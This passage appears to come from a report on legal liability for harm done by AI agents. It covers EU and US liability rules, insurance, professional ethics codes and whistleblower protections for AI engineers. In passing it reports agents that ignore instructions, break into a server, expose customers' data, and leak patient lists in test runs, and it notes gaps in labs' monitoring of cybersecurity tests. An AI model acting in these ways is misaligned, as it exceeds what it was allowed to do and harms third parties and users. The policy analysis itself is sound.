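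A compromise is to keep the negligence standard but presume fault when an agent does something a careful company's agent would not normally do. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light, without examining the car's data. This would help victims of carelessness they could not otherwise prove, but not people harmed despite reasonable care, because the company could rebut the presumption by showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

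### The EU's new product liability rules

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, including AI. As usual in product liability, people who suffer harm must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider legal safety requirements, the product's ability to keep learning, foreseeable misuse and cybersecurity. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control.

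Courts presume a defect when a company refuses to disclose evidence, when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or when it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company may then try to disprove them. These rules address the difficulty of finding a fault inside a machine-learned system.

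Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the cloud provider in Alice's case could not. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property or data that people use for work, purely financial losses, or breaches of privacy. The customers therefore could not recover the money identity thieves stole from them, unless national law or data protection law gave them another claim. If the agent had deleted their family photographs instead of exposing them, the directive would cover the loss.

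Manufacturers also keep the development risk defence, which means they are not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Germany's highest civil court rejected this defence in a 1995 case about a bottle of mineral water that exploded. The industry knew that bottles could have tiny cracks, so the bottler could not rely on the defence even though it might have been unable to find this particular crack. By the same reasoning, a company that knows its agents sometimes ignore instructions should not be able to use the defence each time one does so in a new way, such as by breaking into a server.

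Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they may, within limits, remove the development risk defence. If a country is late, a victim there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before that date. For some years, a victim's rights will therefore depend on where the case is heard and when the company released the agent.

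### American proposals

Congress has not passed any of the four main federal proposals on who should be liable, and any that have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Until Congress or the courts settle the matter, companies and users can't be sure who would be liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

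The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, people could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. Deployers would have the same liability if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law if the lawsuit began afterwards, which would raise the cost of past risks for companies that had set their prices without accounting for this liability.

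Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that one basis for a claim would be the availability of a reasonable alternative design. Alice's victims could win if they found a safer design that the company should have used, but they could not win on this basis if none existed.

Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, concerns hacking and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Targeted News Service carried Hawley's announcement on 1 October 2026, and Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators have introduced the bill. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable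 precautions. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Murphy says executives could go to prison under the bill.

The bill would probably cover much of what happened in 2026, but it is fault-based, so a developer that had taken reasonable precautions would not have to pay Alice's victims. Hawley may also struggle to win over fellow Republicans. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the party and the White House.

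Only Representative Lori Trahan's draft directly addresses harm to third parties that occurs despite everyone taking care. Targeted News Service identifies it as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft, meaning a text for comment before a member formally introduces a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

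Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead give developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use their products at work. According to PYMNTS, developers would qualify only if they published key design specifications and a model card, a document describing how a model performs and where it fails. The bill would override state laws on this kind of liability.

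ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes such immunity as a "carrot" that companies get in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure. Lummis's version makes some sense when a radiologist can compare an AI suggestion with the image, but less when an agent acts before the professional can check anything. And a patient who is harmed even though the doctor was careful might have nobody left to sue.

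The table compares how the rules would apply to Alice's case if every company had taken reasonable care.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Basis of liability | Could the identity theft victims recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted; applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Defect, with presumptions | No, because their loss is purely financial |
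| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Mainly defective design or poor warnings | Perhaps, if a safer design existed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026, not passed | Failure to take reasonable precautions against hacking | No |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft from October 2026 | Harm caused by the agent, even with reasonable care | Probably, depending on the final text |
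| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025, not passed | Immunity for professional use | The immunity would not apply, because Alice was not using the agent as a licensed professional |

### Insurance

Strict liability can compensate victims only if the company can pay. If a start-up with $2 million causes a $50 million loss, its victims lose at least $48 million under any liability rule. The start-up also has little financial reason to prevent the part of the loss it could never pay. Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in a 1986 paper. One solution is to require insurance, as most countries do for cars. Weil recommends this for AI, with more cover for more dangerous systems.

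Insurance spreads the cost of residual harm well when accidents are independent. Suppose 10,000 practices each have a 0.5% chance a year of causing a $1,000,000 loss. An insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, and almost always between 30 and 70. A premium of $5,000 each, plus expenses and a reserve for bad years, would cover them. But if all the practices use one model, and a single flaw makes every agent fail at once, the insurer might have no claims for two centuries and then 10,000 in a day. The average cost would still be $50 million a year, but the insurer would need $10 billion at once.

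Insurers have begun to withdraw cover, partly for this reason. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, released optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of business cover, including policies that protect directors. A company with such a clause might have no cover when its AI agent injures or defames someone. Exclusions vary, so whether a deployer is covered depends on its own policy, including the parts on cyberattacks and professional mistakes.

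In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering specialist cover through the insurance market Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy may help the business that bought the tool more than a third party harmed by it. It could also leave a careful company uncovered if the agent performed as well as expected and still caused the harm.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that insurance can speed up AI adoption and proposes four policy interventions to build a stronger American market. Insurers can also make products safer by charging less for agents with spending limits and confirmation gates. But they have little past data to set such prices, and charging everyone the same removes much of the reason to be careful. Requiring companies to report accidents would help both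 insurers and regulators.

### Caps and shared liability

A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure by leaving losses above the cap with the victims. If a leak costs 2,000 people $3,000 each and the law caps total compensation at $2 million, each person recovers only $1,000. The company also has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap.

The American nuclear industry has a more generous arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any further losses. Model developers could set up a similar fund, which would give them a reason to watch one another's safety, because each would pay for the others' accidents. But AI companies are much more varied than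 nuclear plants, and a careful developer would object to contributing as much as a reckless one. Contributions would have to depend on how many people use a model and what it can do, and an independent body would have to assess those capabilities.

The remaining problem is which company the victim should claim from. IMDA's group considered making a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer, share liability from the start. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. The victim would not have to work out which company's part of the system failed. This can be unfair to the richest company, which may have to pay a bankrupt partner's share. It is still better than leaving the loss with the victim, because companies can choose their partners and ask them for proof of insurance.

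Dividing the cost would involve complex technical evidence and could take years. The group therefore suggested naming one company to pay first, based on its finances or how close it was to the harm. For a consumer product like Alice's assistant, the system provider is the natural choice, because it sold the agent, set its permissions and chose the model. Lior thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. That makes more sense when a general tendency of the model caused the harm. The AI LEAD Act would allow a deployer to be held liable in the developer's place when the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer.

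The right to repayment is worth little if a contract has capped it at a year's fees, as in the earlier example of the dental practice. Durbin and Hawley would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, including in contracts between developers and deployers. Any law that makes one company pay first needs a rule like this, or the loss will stay with the company with the least bargaining power.

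## What must an individual engineer or researcher do?

When an employee makes a careless mistake at work, the victim usually sues the employer, which is also liable and has more money. So individual engineers have little to fear from liability law and get little guidance from it. But professional codes of ethics apply directly to the people who write an agent's tests, see the results and decide whether to release it.

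### What the codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large international society for computing professionals. IEEE grew out of electrical engineering, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. The table compares their codes of ethics.

| | ACM (2018) | IEEE (2020) | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Avoid harm and treat the public good as the central concern | Hold public safety paramount | Hold public safety paramount |
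| Evaluating risk | Analyse possible risks thoroughly, with extraordinary care for machine learning | Make honest, realistic claims and take on only work one is qualified for | Approve only documents that meet the applicable standards |
| Refusing | Let ethical judgement decide whether to accept an assignment | No explicit duty | Do not sign plans that fall short, and withdraw if the employer insists |
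| Reporting | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority |
| Heaviest penalty | Loss of membership | Loss of membership | Loss of membership; state boards control licences |

The codes differ most on what to do when an employer won't listen. NSPE tells engineers to notify an authority. ACM lets its members decide whether to report and warns them that careless reporting can do harm. IEEE does not specify whom its members should tell.

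Only the ACM has a rule written for machine learning. Under that rule, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Nearly every agent is such a system, so an engineer who replaces the model in the dental practice's purchasing agent without repeating the tests is probably breaking the ACM's code.

Codes of ethics may have little effect on what people do. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill presented 11 ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider the ACM's code made no observable difference to their decisions.

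### Why a civil engineer can lose the right to practise

An engineer who seals a set of plans takes responsibility for all of them, including the parts that somebody else worked out. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed a change to the rods that held up the walkways, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineers approved the drawings without checking whether the connection could carry the load. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of two engineers, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan. They argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but a state appeals court upheld the board's decision in 1988.

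The board could do this because state law requires a licensed engineer for much building work. No American state requires a licence to build an AI agent, so an engineer expelled from the ACM can keep working. Many other engineers can also work without a licence, since most states exempt those who work for manufacturers. The national council of licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013, but only 81 people took it before the council dropped it in 2019.

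### Malpractice and licensing

In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued that courts should treat software developers similarly to doctors. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can find a whole industry careless, as Judge Hand did with the tugboat owners who had no radios, but in a malpractice case it usually defers to the profession. Even a doctor whose patient died is then not liable if the doctor followed a practice that competent doctors accept.

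Choi was more cautious in *AI Malpractice* (2024). He argues that society depends on doctors and ordinary software but can still manage without most AI services, so courts have less reason to worry that liability will discourage them. He favours strict liability for now. Later, courts could apply ordinary negligence where experts agree on minimum standards, and malpractice rules where the work still depends on professional judgement. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he adds that negligence usefully directs attention to the people who build AI systems and how carefully they work.

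His caution seems right, because deferring to custom protects the public only if the custom is good. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all had serious gaps in how they monitored cybersecurity tests. Under a malpractice standard, each could have defended its monitoring by citing the practices of the other two.

Licensing could help engineers stand up to their managers. A civil engineer can refuse to seal an unsafe plan because they could lose their licence for sealing it, and the manager knows that the next engineer has the same reason to refuse. But the ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. AI development has even less settled practice to base an exam on. Hundreds of people may work on one model, and none of them can vouch for all of it. A compulsory degree and exam would also shut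 out many self-taught programmers.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Since 2016 British regulators have been able to fine or ban senior bank managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run. A similar rule could require a named executive to sign the safety case for a high-risk agent. That person would need the power to stop the release, because otherwise they would take the blame for a decision they didn't control.

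### Whose job do engineers think it is?

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). They asked about the questions in responsible AI guidelines, such as how a system might harm people. The engineers often thought that answering these questions was beyond their power or ability, or was not their job. Many believed it was the job of the next or previous person in the supply chain. Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing what is inside them.

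The engineers had a point, because someone who writes a browser tool cannot know that a dental practice will use it, but that person can tell the next company how the tool fails. Widder and Nafus similarly want engineers to think about their obligations to the people they deal with, because a checklist that assumes one person can see and control the whole system is too demanding.

Other engineers see a problem but can't fix it. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Job insecurity and employers' incentives often kept practitioners from resolving their concerns. Both studies help explain how engineers think, but neither used a representative sample, and both predate most of today's agents.

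Many employees at the leading AI companies now accept that their own work is dangerous. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at these companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Widder and Nafus's engineers looked for somebody responsible elsewhere in their supply chain, whereas these companies are responding to their rivals.

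### What to do about a danger

Suppose an engineer at the company that sells the purchasing agent finds that the agent attached a patient list to an email to a supplier in three of 400 test runs. The company plans to release this version on Monday to 1,000 practices, which together place 20,000 orders a week. If the tests are representative, the agent will leak about 150 lists a week.

The engineer has roughly six options, listed in order of increasing personal risk. The table gives the legal protection for each in California, where many AI companies are based, and under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

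| Step | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Record the danger | No specific protection for taking copies | No liability for obtaining the information, unless doing so was a crime |
| Raise it internally | Protects reports of illegal conduct and, for some staff, of catastrophic risk | Protects reports of breaches of EU law in the areas the directive covers |
| Refuse to take part | Protects refusal to break the law | The directive covers reporting, not refusal |
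| Go outside the company | Protects reports to certain authorities, but not to private evaluators | Protects reports to the competent authorities, even if the person has not told the employer |
| Resign | A contract cannot forbid protected reports | Protection continues after the person leaves |
| Go public | No explicit protection | Protects people if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent, among other cases |

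The engineer should write down the date, the version, how to reproduce the leak, and the estimate of 150 a week, and keep this record in the company's system. Taking patient files home would harm the patients again and give the company a separate reason to fire the engineer. However, US trade secrets law lets people give confidential information to a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

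An engineer who finds a safety problem should raise it with their manager and ask for a specific decision, such as delaying the release until the agent completes 1,000 runs without a leak. If the manager refuses, the engineer should go to someone who can stop the release. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous channel for certain reports. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify that person. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet a stricter test, "reasonable cause" to believe the report, to be protected from retaliation.

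An engineer usually needs to refuse only the dangerous part of the work, for example by declining to approve a release that leaks medical records while offering to fix the leak. California protects this refusal if the release would break the law, as this one well might. An engineer who refuses to release a dangerous but legal agent has less protection, because most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason.

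The engineer can report the leak of patient lists to an authority outside the company, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in all industries who report illegal conduct. SB 53 goes beyond illegal conduct, but only for "covered employees", whom FindLaw defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if it results from a catastrophic risk, such as a risk of more than 50 deaths. The leak is far too small to qualify. The engineer's employer is probably not covered either, since SB 53 applies to developers that have trained models with extraordinary computing power, and in January 2026 LawAI knew of only two, OpenAI and xAI.

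The EU directive protects more people, including contractors, but it too covers only reports of a breach of the law. The EU has postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, so for now there are fewer breaches to report. Reporting the leak would be covered, because the directive also applies to data protection.

**Resigning** ends the engineer's own part in the release but does nothing for the patients unless somebody else acts. It can also be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

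Going public can warn victims whom nobody else will tell, but it can also reveal a flaw to attackers before anyone has fixed it. The engineer could warn practices to stop using the agent without explaining how to trigger the leak.

The order is only a default. If the agent is already leaking records and the manager won't act, the engineer should not wait for a monthly update. California and the EU both let people go straight to the authorities.

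### How far the law protects them

Retaliation is hard to prove because companies rarely give it as their reason for firing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for employees to win. The employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons, according to FindLaw. A court can also halt the retaliation before trial, and it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak up. The threat of a lawsuit by the employee matters more than the state's fine for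 retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation and negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

SB 53 does not protect contractors from retaliation, though they often test models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill. LawAI notes that outside evaluators also have no protection from retaliation.

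There is no federal whistleblower law for AI workers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a Senate bill led by Chuck Grassley, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Unlike SB 53, it would not require the danger to threaten more than 50 people. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

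Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill could still leave out evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. The bill's prospects also looked poor in the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

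### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council on 8 October, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

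According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said its decision to fire them was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

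Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The answer depends on what the researchers sent, what the policy said, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from others. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is correct. It protects reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager at OpenAI, so telling METR about a danger does not count. This is a serious gap, because an outside evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. Lawmakers could close it by protecting reports to any evaluator the company has hired or invited in. Until they do, a company that invites an evaluator should put in writing what its staff may share and whom they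 can ask if unsure, and staff should make sure they have that written permission.

The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing them, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it.

### Leave or stay?

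In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company, though he publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, asked safety-minded staff to quit. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns against motivated reasoning, and says that for years he believed whatever let him keep doing work he loved. His argument could be right even though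 he has an interest in the outcome as the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that builds safer AI and wants to recruit such people.

Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Many insiders also believe that less careful people would replace them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because others will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

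The prospect of a less effective replacement is a weaker reason to stay than it looks. If a researcher finds four serious flaws a year and a replacement would find three, staying means only one more flaw is found each year, and the researcher might do more good elsewhere. The case for staying is much stronger for someone whose replacement would find none, or who can delay a release.

The evidence is mixed on whether employees can change their companies' decisions. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had warned that model tests were poorly supervised, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. But in the same month, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier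 taken steps to pause training partly in response to employees' concerns. Public embarrassment over the incidents probably helped too, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved on their own.

Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR. He thinks the public will not support slowing AI down while outsiders cannot see what is happening inside AI companies. His approach works only if some employees stay at the companies and are free to talk to evaluators, so the dismissals at OpenAI matter to both sides of the argument.

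A researcher who can stop an unsafe test has a good reason to stay at their company, while one whose warnings change nothing and whose work mainly speeds up the next release has little reason to. Those who stay could write down what would make them leave, such as an order to hide an incident, and give a copy to a friend outside the company. They will then find it harder to talk themselves into staying if one of those things happens.
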